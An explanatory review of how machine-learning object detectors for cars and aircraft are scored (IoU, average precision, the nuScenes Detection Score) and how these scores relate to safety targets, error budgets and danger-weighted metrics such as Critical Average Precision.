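# Performance metrics for machine learning components and the safety requirements of vehicles and aircraft

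## How detectors are scored and how safety targets are set

An object detector is a program that takes data from a camera, radar or laser scanner (lidar) and returns a list of the objects around a vehicle. In automated cars it is nearly always a neural network, trained on many thousands of images or scans in which people have marked the objects by hand. Developers are building similar networks to find runways and taxiways for aircraft. If a car's detector leaves a pedestrian off the list, the planner, which chooses the car's path, will not brake for that person.

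Machine learning researchers judge a detector by running it on a fixed set of labelled recordings and computing an average score, most often the mean average precision. Safety engineers set a limit on how often the whole vehicle may cause harm, then work out what each part must achieve to meet it. A high average score does not by itself show that the vehicle meets this limit. Researchers have tried to close this gap by scoring errors according to their danger, deriving error limits from vehicle hazards, and changing how networks are trained and how they report confidence. This work uses terms from both machine learning and safety engineering.

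### From boxes to average precision

*3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Mao, Shi and colleagues (2022), describes the usual output for one object as a box with seven numbers (three coordinates for the centre, then length, width, height and heading angle) and a class such as car or pedestrian. A detector that works in the plane of a camera image returns a rectangle instead. Each box also has a confidence, usually between 0 and 1, and the deployed system acts only on boxes above a fixed confidence, the operating threshold. A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that boxes with confidence 0.9 are right nine times in ten. The scores below do not depend on calibration, because they use confidence only to rank the boxes.

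To score the list, an evaluator must decide which boxes count as finds. The older rule compares areas or volumes. For a predicted box $B$ and a true box $G$, the intersection over union is

$$\text{IoU}(B,G) = \frac{|B \cap G|}{|B \cup G|},$$

which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, give 0.5 as the typical threshold for a match.

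The same position error lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) point out in *nuScenes*, which introduced a widely used public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, that a slightly misplaced box on a pedestrian can have no overlap with the true one. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) lists the average box lengths in that dataset as about 0.73 m for a pedestrian and 4.62 m for a car. If both boxes are shifted by 0.73 m along their length, the pedestrian's IoU falls to 0, while the car's is still 3.89/5.35, or 0.73, enough to pass even the stricter threshold of 0.7 that evaluators commonly set for cars.

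Caesar and colleagues therefore match by centre distance, counting a box as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre on the ground. They repeat the scoring at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. The shifted boxes above would both fail at 0.5 m and pass at the other three distances. Switching from IoU to centre distance can reverse a ranking. For bicycles, it moved MonoDIS, a camera-only detector, above both lidar detectors in the comparison. Neither rule comes from an analysis of driving, and at 4 m a box can be off by more than the width of a traffic lane and still count as correct.

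The evaluator then pairs boxes with objects one to one. In the common procedure, which *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) sets out, it goes through the boxes of a class from the most to the least confident and gives each a true object if one is close enough. Each true object can match only once, so a second box on the same pedestrian is an error. A box without an object is a false alarm (a false positive), and an object without a box is a miss (a false negative). Two ratios follow:

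$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct boxes}}{\text{all boxes}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct boxes}}{\text{all true objects}}.$$

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, has no clear meaning for object detectors. *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) notes that nobody labels regions without objects, so nobody can count how often the detector correctly reported nothing.

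Suppose a small test set contains four pedestrians, A to D, and the detector returns five boxes.

| Rank | Confidence | Outcome | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | finds A | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | finds B | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | false alarm (second box on A) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | finds C | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
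| 5 | 0.30 | false alarm (a signpost) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Pedestrian D never appears in the list. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Most evaluators first smooth the curve by giving each recall level the best precision available at that level or any higher one:

$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 \max_{r' \ge r} p(r')\, dr.$$

In the example, the smoothed precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then 0, because the detector misses D at every threshold. The area under the curve is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.6875. Evaluators who follow COCO, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, sample the curve at 101 evenly spaced recall levels, which gives 0.691 for the same detections.

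AP describes the whole ranked list and does not depend on the operating threshold. A car that acts on boxes above 0.8 would miss two of these four pedestrians and raise no false alarms. With the threshold at 0.5, it would miss one and raise one false alarm. The AP is 0.69 in both cases. The signpost, in the fifth and last row, does not affect the AP. Under this formula, a developer can add low-confidence boxes without ever lowering the score, and some of them will match real objects, which can raise it. Deniz and Koçyiğit measured the effect on their own detector. When they lowered the confidence a box needed to enter the list from 0.5 to 0.2, the number of boxes rose from 143,012 to 277,291 and the mean average precision rose by 0.031. A planner that had to react to every box would have to handle about 134,000 more, including any false alarms among them.

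Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes. Many image benchmarks also average over several thresholds for how closely a predicted box must overlap the true one, measured as intersection over union (IoU). *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), a study of Indian traffic, follows COCO and uses the mean over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 as its main score. Each class has the same weight however many objects it contains, so a detector with a middling mAP can do well on some classes and badly on others. Deniz and Koçyiğit's training-free detector has an mAP of 0.298, with an AP of 0.637 on pedestrians and 0.009 on trailers.

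### The nuScenes Detection Score

A planner needs more than the presence of an object. It has to know how far away the object is and how fast it is moving, and mAP measures the first only coarsely and the second not at all. Caesar and colleagues therefore combined mAP with five errors, which they compute over the boxes that lie within 2 m of a true object and then average over classes. The errors are the distance between centres in metres, the mismatch in size (one minus the IoU once position and heading are aligned), the error in heading in radians, the error in velocity in metres per second, and the share of wrong attributes, such as sitting for standing. With $e_1$ to $e_5$ for these, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) is

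$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1,e_k)\bigr)\right].$$

CenterPoint, a lidar detector that Deniz and Koçyiğit used as a reference, has an mAP of 0.596 and errors of 0.292, 0.255, 0.302, 0.259 and 0.194. Subtracting each error from 1 and adding the results gives 3.698. Adding five times the mAP (2.980) and dividing by 10 gives a score of 0.668.

The extra terms can distinguish detectors with similar mAP. In the original nuScenes comparison, the lidar detector PointPillars and the camera detector MonoDIS had almost the same mAP, 30.5% and 30.4%, but their NDS was 45.3% and 38.4%. PointPillars had an average velocity error of 0.32 m/s, compared with 1.55 m/s for MonoDIS. The velocity term accounts for 6.8 of the 6.9 points between their NDS scores, since the differences in the other four error terms nearly cancel.

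The formula gives no credit for any error of 1 or more, so a velocity error of 1.55 m/s lowers the score as much as one of 15 m/s. For the same reason, Deniz and Koçyiğit's NDS did not change when their heading error improved from 1.311 to 1.099 radians. A missed object has no predicted box to measure, so it lowers the score only through mAP, unless recall for its class is below 10%, in which case the protocol sets all five of the class's errors to 1. The protocol excludes pedestrians beyond 40 m, vehicles beyond 50 m, and any object that returned no lidar or radar signal, so missing them does not affect the score.

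### Hazard, exposure and risk

Safety engineers begin with the harm and work back to the component. A hazard is a system state or event that could lead to harm. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) gives the example of following another vehicle too closely. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard can cause harm. For example, failing to see a pedestrian matters only when there is a pedestrian the vehicle could hit. Risk combines the frequency of the harm with its severity, and engineers accept a lower frequency for more severe harm.

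An example with invented numbers shows how the terms are related for the hazard of not braking for a pedestrian in the car's path. If the car encounters such a pedestrian once in ten hours of driving, the exposure is 0.1 encounters per hour. Each encounter lasts from first sight to passing, so it covers many camera frames. If the car fails to brake in one encounter in 100,000, the hazard occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. If half of those failures injure someone, the rate of harm is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Whether that is tolerable depends on the severity of the injuries.

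Engineers then work backwards from the collision limit to the failure rate allowed for each component. Suppose the limit for this kind of collision is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a failure of perception, planning or braking is enough on its own to cause one. The three failure rates may then add up to no more than 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers might allot 5 × 10⁻⁸ to perception, 3 × 10⁻⁸ to planning and 2 × 10⁻⁸ to the brakes, and each share is called an error budget. At 0.1 encounters per hour, and on the cautious assumption that every failure ends in a collision, perception may fail in no more than one encounter in two million. The recall of 0.75 in the earlier example is far from that, but the two figures are not yet comparable because recall was measured over pedestrians in separate images, not over whole encounters.

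A system's failure rate depends on its architecture as well as on the failure rates of its parts. If two sensing channels must both fail before a car misses a pedestrian, and each fails in one encounter in 1,000, both fail in one in a million, provided that the failures are independent. Fog that blinds both channels at once breaks that independence and makes joint failure more likely. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, car and rail industries, cites two aviation requirements for a highly critical function of a large transport aircraft, such as flight control: no single failure may lead to loss of the function, and the rate of loss must not exceed 10⁻⁹ per hour.

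A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is too low to measure by waiting for failures, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead measure the failure rates of individual components, which are much higher, and calculate how those failures would have to combine to make the function fail.

### Rates and rigour

Some safety requirements limit how often harm may occur, and others prescribe how carefully engineers must develop a component. In aviation, engineers judge how severe the loss of a function would be and assign a development assurance level, from E for no safety effect to A for catastrophic. Carmakers who follow ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in automotive electronics, assign an integrity level from A to D, where D is the most demanding. Higher levels require more thorough reviews and stricter testing and documentation. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 software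 methods in the edition of ISO 26262 they examined, with recommendations that depended on the level. Developers never have to state the software's error rate under this approach, which rests on the reasoning that enough rigour makes the remaining risk acceptable.

The standards treat hardware failures as partly random and software faults as wholly systematic. Nobody can predict when radiation will make a particular memory cell fail, but a large batch of cells fails at a steady rate, which engineers can measure and use in their calculations. A software fault produces the same wrong result whenever the triggering input arrives, and only a design change removes it. Engineers who knew a fault well enough to say how often it would occur would repair it. Developers therefore try to prevent software faults, search for those that remain, and design the system to tolerate the rest.

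A learned detector does not fit this arrangement, because its developers expect it to be wrong on some inputs even when its code is correct. Delseny and colleagues call machine learning models stochastic by nature and conclude that the existing software standards do not apply to them. "Stochastic" goes a little far, since a trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same image. A failure rate is still meaningful because the detector encounters an endless variety of images on the road, and its wrong answers are too numerous to list in advance or repair one by one. Its failures can therefore be described by a frequency, much like those of the memory cell.

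Machine learning components are also harder to verify and test rigorously. Salay and Czarnecki find that people can write only a partial specification for recognising a pedestrian. A training set does not complete it, because the set covers a finite number of cases and may not represent the rest. By their count, which weights each method by how strongly ISO 26262 recommends it, the lack of a specification rules out about half of the standard's verification and testing methods. Even where a specification exists, an uninterpretable network rules out about three quarters of the verification methods, though it hardly affects testing.

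In a chapter marked as work in progress, Delseny and colleagues distinguish three cases by comparing the model's own error rate with the acceptable risk. If the model's rate is far below the acceptable risk, ordinary engineering faults dominate and the existing standards suffice. If the two are similar, developers have to control both model errors and engineering faults and add their rates together. If the model's rate is far higher, stricter coding rules do not help, and the system needs an independent way to catch the errors. With the invented budget of one failure in two million encounters, a network that missed one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters would fall in the third case, and the independent check would have to catch all but one in 2,000 of its misses.

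## Why average scores count harmless and dangerous errors alike

The perception budget in the earlier example, one failure in two million encounters, limits how often something harmful happens. Recall and AP are averages over labelled objects. The argument against treating such an average as evidence of safety rests on three premises:

- The average gives each error a weight that has nothing to do with its consequences.
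- The consequences of errors range from a fatal collision to nothing at all.
- Detectors differ in where they make their errors, so one may miss mostly distant parked cars while another misses cars in its own lane.

If three premises hold, two detectors with the same average score can carry very different risks, and the one with the better average may be the more dangerous. The first premise, that the average gives harmless and dangerous errors the same weight, follows from the formulas. Few people would dispute the second, that errors differ in their consequences. The evidence is mixed on the third, that real detectors differ enough in where they err for this to matter.

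### The two expectations

Recall is the simplest average. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the detector misses object $i$ of the $n$ objects in the test set, and 0 if it finds it. Then

$$1-\text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i ,$$

which is the chance of missing an object picked at random from the test set. Every object has the weight $1/n$.

Risk is an expectation too, but over the conditions in which people will use the vehicle. Let $z$ be an encounter drawn from those conditions, $M(z)$ be 1 if the vehicle fails to perceive the object in time, and $h(z)$ be the harm that follows on average. With $\lambda$ encounters per hour, $\varphi$ needless reactions to false alarms per hour and $g$ the harm of one such reaction,

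$$\text{risk per hour} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}\bigl[M(z)\,h(z)\bigr] + \varphi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}\bigl[g\bigr].$$

*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) scores collision warnings in much the same way. It averages the probability of each kind of error over traffic states, weighted by how often each state occurs, and assigns separate penalties to missed collisions and false alarms.

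Mean average precision (mAP) does not weight all errors equally, though researchers often write that it does. Because mAP gives each class the same weight, one miss among 100 labelled trailers lowers it about as much as 100 misses among 10,000 cars. A false alarm with high confidence also lowers it more than one with low confidence. But none of these weights depends on whether the car was about to hit the object.

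### Four differences

Missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers recall by the same amount as missing a vehicle 10 m ahead on a collision course (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*). Similarly, a detector that always reports a phantom car directly in front has roughly the same mAP as one that always reports it 30 m behind (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020, *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*).

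The rule for matching predicted boxes to objects also ignores how dangerous an error is. With a 2 m limit on centre distance, a box placed 2.1 m too close to the car counts as a miss plus a false alarm, though a planner could probably cope with it. A box placed 1.9 m too far away counts as correct, even though it makes the planner overestimate the stopping room by 1.9 m. For this reason, *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) requires a safe box to cover the object as seen from the vehicle and to be no farther away than the object.

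A constructed example shows how far the weights can matter. Of 1,000 objects in a test set, 100 lie in the vehicle's path.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among the 100 objects in the path | 0 | 20 |
| Misses among the 900 other objects | 50 | 10 |
| Recall on all objects | 95% | 97% |
| Recall on objects in the path | 100% | 80% |

B has the higher recall, but it misses one in five of the objects that the vehicle could hit. Suppose a miss in the path does harm $w$ and a miss elsewhere does harm $v$. A's total harm is $50v$ and B's is $20w + 10v$, so B is safer only if $v$ is more than half of $w$. Drivers would not consider missing a van parked in a side street more than half as harmful as missing a pedestrian on the road ahead.

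The nuScenes dataset has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, according to Philion and colleagues, or about 5.6 hours of driving. If a pedestrian is in the car's path once every ten hours, as assumed earlier, we would expect the dataset to contain about half of one such encounter. The score therefore depends mostly on pedestrians the car was never going to hit.

The average also depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose a detector misses 1% of objects by day and 10% at night. On a test set with one tenth of its objects at night, it misses 1.9%. In a taxi service that encounters half of its objects at night, the same detector misses 5.5%.

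Evaluators count boxes in single frames, but a collision happens in an encounter that spans many frames. Kaul and colleagues show a real vehicle, almost directly ahead of the car, for which BEVFusion, a detector that uses lidar and cameras, produced no matching box for about 16 seconds. At ten labelled frames per second, that is about 160 misses. The detector's recall would have been the same if it had missed 160 different vehicles for one frame each. A tracker, the software that carries objects forward from frame to frame, would probably have bridged all of those one-frame gaps.

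Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's performance across all confidence thresholds, but a deployed vehicle uses only one, so the detector with the higher AP may perform worse at that threshold.

Suppose detector C has a precision of 1.00 up to a recall of 0.70 and finds no more objects at any threshold, which gives an AP of 0.70. Detector D has a precision of 0.80 at every recall up to 0.90, which gives an AP of 0.72. If the vehicle can tolerate one false alarm in every five boxes, D is the better choice because it finds 90% of the objects. If it can tolerate only one in ten, D has no usable threshold, while C still finds 70%.

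Comparing detectors at one shared threshold does not remove the problem. Kaul and colleagues ran three detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.1 and listed the shared threshold as a limitation, because the detectors are calibrated differently and the same threshold gives each a different balance of misses and false alarms.

### When the rankings agree

The example of A and B depends on B's misses clustering in the vehicle's path. For any test set, with $h_i$ the harm of missing object $i$ and bars for averages over the objects,

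$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i h_i = \bar{m}\,\bar{h} + \text{Cov}(m,h).$$

The covariance is positive if a detector tends to miss dangerous objects, negative if it tends to miss harmless ones, and zero if its misses fall evenly on both. Recall determines $\bar{m}$ but gives no information about the covariance.

If harm is 1 for objects in the path and 0 for the others, $\bar{h}$ is 0.1. For A, the product is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 and the covariance is −0.005, so they sum to zero. For B, the product is 0.003 and the covariance is 0.017, so they sum to 0.020. If both detectors had spread their misses evenly across all objects, A would have missed five objects in the path and B three, and recall would have ranked them correctly.

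Philion and colleagues tested both situations with artificial errors. They compared the nuScenes Detection Score with their own planner-centric metric, which measures how much detection errors change a trained planner's chosen path. When they randomly shifted, turned and resized the true boxes, dropped them with a fixed probability, or added phantom cars in random places, the two scores worsened together. They then removed five vehicles from each scene, chosen by distance or by speed. The nuScenes score hardly depended on which five they removed, but the planner-centric metric was much worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast. These results match the prediction from the covariance, although the planner's reaction is only a proxy for danger.

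Real detectors may not differ this much. Kaul and colleagues compared three of them on cars and trucks in two public datasets, and called a miss critical if avoiding the object would at some moment have required braking at 4 m/s² or more. In all four combinations of dataset and class, detectors with higher recall also had fewer critical misses. For cars in nuScenes, the three detectors missed 3,252, 3,554 and 3,865 vehicles over some stretch of time, of which 696, 764 and 919 were critical, or between 21% and 24% for each detector.

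This is weak support for recall, because the filter that Kaul and colleagues used to select possible collisions ignores lanes. They estimate that about 90% of the critical car misses in nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, weighted objects by danger and compared nine detectors on the same dataset. The best detector in the nuScenes ranking was often not the best in the danger-weighted one. The two rankings can therefore agree or disagree for real detectors, and the average alone is not enough to tell which.

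### Ranking detectors and showing that one is safe

Even if the rankings always agreed, the average would not show that a vehicle meets its limit. If errors are evenly spread, B misses three objects in 100 and A misses five, but this does not show whether B fails in fewer than one encounter in two million. AP does not account for hours of driving or the amount of harm, so no AP value, however high, can be converted into a rate of harmful events.

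Mean average precision (mAP) depends partly on choices unrelated to driving. Liao and colleagues cite surveys that found more than ten ways of calculating it, and they warn that researchers could tune the settings to get a better score.

Most of the fault therefore lies in how the score is used. A developer who chooses between two versions of a network every week needs a quick, repeatable comparison, and mAP provides one. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) accepts that the standard measures are effective for ranking average localisation quality, but objects that they treat a box that leaves the near side of a close obstacle uncovered much like any other mistake. The metric itself is at fault only where detectors differ in how dangerous their errors are, and changing the metric's weights can address that.

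Changing the weights does not remove the other three differences. Kaul and colleagues say their danger-based measures are suitable for finding failures worth examining but not for safety certification. Liao and colleagues note that a detector could fully satisfy their safety requirement by placing every box just in front of the vehicle, but the vehicle would then never move. They propose using the requirement alongside accuracy.

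### Why more recall is not the remedy

A developer can reduce misses by lowering the operating threshold, but this produces more false alarms. Ceccarelli and Montecchi treat false alarms mainly as a reliability problem, since a car that stops needlessly interrupts its service. Needless braking also injures people. At 30 m/s, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 m before braking. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) describes how such delays add up along a line of cars, so a later car may not stop in time even if the first follower does.

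The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated hard braking by automated cars. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), hard braking by Zoox's cars contributed to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users (people such as cyclists and motorcyclists), and three of them caused injuries. Zoox had 258 of these cars. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports 7,632 hard-braking events by Cruise's automated cars and ten crashes to which the cars contributed, four of them with injuries. The investigators counted hard-braking events whether or not the braking was appropriate, so the count does not give a rate of needless braking. In their recalls, both companies mentioned wrong predictions or excessive caution, so these cases show what needless braking can do but not how often a detector's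 false alarm caused it.

False alarms, like misses, vary in how dangerous they are. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an investigation of 695,000 Tesla cars after drivers complained of sudden slowing, typically by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, with nothing in the lane ahead. The investigators identified no collisions and judged the demonstrated hazard low, but said that closing the case did not rule out a defect. Drivers had usually overridden the braking by pressing the accelerator, and a driverless car would have no one to do this.

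The number of false alarms is also a poor guide to how much needless braking they cause. In the comparison by Kaul and colleagues, the detection and tracking system AB3DMOT reported fewer phantom cars in nuScenes than CenterPoint did, 36,239 against 40,172. But its phantoms lasted longer, and a car would have lost a total of 60,242 m/s of speed avoiding them, compared with 39,955 m/s for CenterPoint's.

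*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an emergency-braking system for a simulated driving challenge. An early setting triggered at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but it also triggered in 29 of 46 runs where nothing was wrong. The challenge does not set a scene's score to zero when another vehicle hits the car from behind, so the scoring favors cautious braking. According to the paper, such braking would be a severe hazard on real roads.

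The system in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) makes the opposite trade-off. With crossing traffic, it braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials (1.12%) and failed to brake in 24.2% of 34,663 avoidable collisions. Its designers accepted this many misses because it is a last resort behind the main driving system.

Even a 1.12% rate of needless braking may be too high on the road, where harmless crossings are far more common than in the trials. Suppose one crossing in 100,000 would end in a collision. At the same error rates, the brake would stop the car needlessly about 1,120 times in 100,000 crossings and prevent 0.76 collisions on average. That is nearly 1,500 needless stops per collision prevented. If more than one in 1,500 of those stops caused an equally severe rear-end crash, the brake would do more harm than good.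 Ordinary crossings are probably easier to judge than those in the trials, which would make the real number of needless stops lower.

The best threshold depends on the costs of both errors. In the scheme of *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, let $p$ be the probability of a collision, $R_{FN}$ the cost of missing one and $R_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of $p\,R_{FN}$, and raising the alarm has one of $(1-p)\,R_{FP}$. The alarm is therefore worthwhile when

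$$p > \frac{R_{FP}}{R_{FP}+R_{FN}}.$$

If a missed collision is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the system should react once the probability of a collision, $p$, exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If a motorcycle is following closely and a missed collision is only twice as bad as a false alarm, the system should wait until $p$ exceeds 1/3.

The harm a false alarm does also depends on how the vehicle brakes. *Vision Zero* (2019) notes that manufacturers tune emergency braking for very few false alarms, and accept more misses, because an abrupt stop is dangerous when someone is close behind. It proposes braking earlier and limiting how quickly deceleration builds up, so that a false alarm doesn't jolt the driver or surprise the one behind. Designers could then lower the detection threshold and miss fewer vehicles with the same sensors.

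## Weighting detection errors by the danger of the object

An evaluator can make dangerous misses count for more by weighting each object before averaging. The weight should reflect the object's criticality, which is how necessary it is to perceive that object at that moment to avoid harm. The metrics below either estimate criticality from recorded positions, speeds and object types or score how safely a predicted box is placed. None of them runs a planner, so they work on any dataset with the necessary labels.

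### Distance, closest approach and time

Ceccarelli and Montecchi build the weight from three quantities. One is the distance $d$ between the car and the object now. For the other two they subtract the car's velocity from the object's, so that they can treat the car as standing still while the object moves along a straight line. They then find the shortest distance $r$ between the car and that line, and the time $\Delta t$ until the object reaches the nearest point. For an object at position $p$ with relative velocity $v$,

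$$r = \frac{|p_x v_y - p_y v_x|}{|v|}, \qquad \Delta t = -\frac{p \cdot v}{|v|^2}.$$

Each quantity becomes a weight between 0 and 1 through the same downward parabola:

$$\kappa_d = \max\left(0,\,1-\frac{d^2}{D^2}\right),\quad \kappa_r = \max\left(0,\,1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\right),\quad \kappa_t = \max\left(0,\,1-\frac{\Delta t^2}{T^2}\right).$$

The evaluator chooses the limits $D$, $R$ and $T$, beyond which a quantity adds nothing. The object's final weight is

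$$\kappa = 1-(1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t),$$

which rises when any of the three rises and equals 1 as soon as one of them does.

Suppose the car drives at 10 m/s and the limits are 30 m, 20 m and 8 s, which Ceccarelli and Montecchi use in one of their illustrations. Two other cars are both 19 m ahead and 8 m to the right. One is crossing from right to left at 7.5 m/s, and the other is driving in the same direction as our car at 15 m/s.

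| | Crossing car | Car driving away |
|---|---|---|
| Distance now | 20.6 m, weight 0.53 | 20.6 m, weight 0.53 |
| Closest approach | 5.0 m, weight 0.94 | already past, weight 0 |
| Time to closest approach | 1.6 s, weight 0.96 | already past, weight 0 |
| Combined weight | 0.999 | 0.53 |

The crossing car rightly gets more weight than the receding one, but the gap is small. Ceccarelli and Montecchi introduce their idea with a car that is pulling away and call its detection irrelevant, yet the receding car here gets more than half the maximum weight. Its weight depends on the limit $D$. It would be 0 with a limit of 20 m and 0.83 with 50 m, while the crossing car's weight stays above 0.99 across this range.

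The formula also gives odd results for the vehicle directly ahead. If it is 20 m away and travels at exactly our speed, the model uses distance alone, which gives a weight of 0.56. If it is slower by a tenth of a metre per second, the line of its relative motion passes through our car, so $r$ is 0 and the weight jumps to 1. A car parked 40 m ahead and 3 m to the side of our path gets 0.99, because a closest approach of 3 m is small next to a limit of 20 m. At these settings, the model distinguishes objects ahead from receding ones better than collisions from near passes.

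### Critical Average Precision

The weights then replace the counts in recall and precision. Write $\kappa$ for the weight computed from an object's true position and speed, and $\kappa'$ for the weight computed from the detector's estimates. With sums over found objects (TP), missed objects (FN) and false alarms (FP), the weighted versions are

$$R_S = \frac{\sum_{TP}\kappa'}{\sum_{TP}\kappa+\sum_{FN}\kappa}, \qquad P_R = \frac{\sum_{TP}\kappa}{\sum_{TP}\kappa'+\sum_{FP}\kappa'},$$

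both capped at 1. Critical Average Precision is the area under the curve of $P_R$ against $R_S$ as the confidence threshold varies.

If a detector finds only one of the two cars in the table and locates it perfectly, its ordinary recall is 0.5 whichever car it finds, but its weighted recall is 0.65 for the crossing car and 0.35 for the other. Because the numerator of $R_S$ uses the detector's own estimates, a detector that reports the objects it finds as closer than they are can raise its weighted recall and partly offset its misses. Underestimating distance also lowers $P_R$, which limits the gain.

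Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on nuScenes, scoring car detection under 1,500 combinations of the three limits. The ranking differed from the AP ranking in 567 combinations at a matching distance of 0.5 m and in 1,425 at 4 m. The detector with the best AP, a lidar network labelled REG1.6, led the closely related SSNREG by 0.874 to 0.872 at a matching distance of 2 m. With limits of 10 m, 35 m and 8 s, SSNREG led by 0.891 to 0.884.

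That example comes from the combinations that changed the ranking most, and the gap is still less than 0.01. Training the same network twice might produce a difference that large. The safer conclusion is that several of these detectors score too closely on both metrics to tell which is better.

### Adding the severity of a collision

The weight $\kappa$ is the same for a cyclist and a lorry that move alike. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, include the harm that a collision would do. Their score, which they first presented at a conference in 2020, starts from ordinary detection quality:

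$$S_D = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{MODA}+\text{MODP}), \qquad \text{MODA} = 1-\frac{\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}}{\text{true objects}}.$$

MODP is the mean IoU of the matched boxes. Before averaging, the evaluator scales down the IoU of boxes that cover their object badly, and does so more strictly for nearby objects. If a system also tracks objects over time, it gets a similar tracking score, and the evaluator takes a weighted mean of the two scores.

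The evaluator next looks for missed objects that could cause a collision. This involves predicting the movement of the car and every object over 1.1 times the car's braking time, which is 2.2 s for a car at 15 m/s that can brake at 7.5 m/s² and longer on a slippery road. A missed object is critical if it comes within the safety distance given by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formulas for the gaps a careful driver keeps. The evaluator estimates the outcome of the worst such collision from the impact speed and the type of road user, then multiplies the frame's score by 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries or 0 for probable death. The score is also multiplied by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as the delay in detecting objects inside the safety distance grows from 0.1 s to the full braking time.

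Volk and colleagues illustrate this with a scene from KITTI, a public dataset of recorded drives, in which they raised the speeds to create a possible collision. A detector found five of the nine objects without a false alarm, but one of the four it missed was a cyclist on a collision course. If the five boxes had a mean IoU of 0.8, MODA would be 0.56 and $S_D$ would be 0.68. If the worst miss threatened minor injuries, the score would fall from 0.68 to 0.51, but missing the cyclist reduces it to 0. A detector that missed all nine objects would also score 0, so the score cannot rank detectors on a frame once each has missed someone the vehicle could kill.

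On KITTI, the detector Faster-RCNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). The reversal was larger in a simulated motorway scene, where RRC had the lowest mAP of the three detectors (0.04) and YOLOv3 the highest (0.21), but RRC had the best safety score (0.19 against 0.14). Volk and colleagues conclude that RRC found the fewest objects but the most collision-relevant ones.

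Most of RRC's safety score of 0.19 appears to come from MODP. RRC's recall of 0.04 and precision of 0.89 imply a MODA of about 0.035, which can contribute no more than about 0.02 to the score. Since MODP covers only matched boxes, a detector that finds very few objects but outlines them accurately scores well on it. Volk and colleagues' scale puts every safety score up to 0.2 in its lowest class, "insufficient, high risk of fatality", so none of the three detectors would be acceptable.

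Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, drop the detection delay and the tracking score, which they consider too closely correlated with the rest, and replace the fixed steps with curves. For a vehicle $t$ seconds from a collision, the criticality is

$$C = \frac{1}{1+e^{3(t-2.5)}},$$

or 0.99 at one second, 0.82 at two and 0.01 at four. To cover near misses, they apply the same curve to the time until closest approach, and a similar one to the closest distance, centred on 4.5 m. They also score vehicles approaching from behind. The object's criticality is the largest of these values. As a result, a car that will pass 30 m to the side in one second gets 0.99, because the time curve alone is enough.

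The severity $I$ comes from regression models fitted to accident records. For a pedestrian of age $A$ hit at speed $V$, the probability of at least a serious injury is

$$P = \frac{e^{x}}{1+e^{x}}, \qquad x = -2.9893+0.0013V^2+0.0286A.$$

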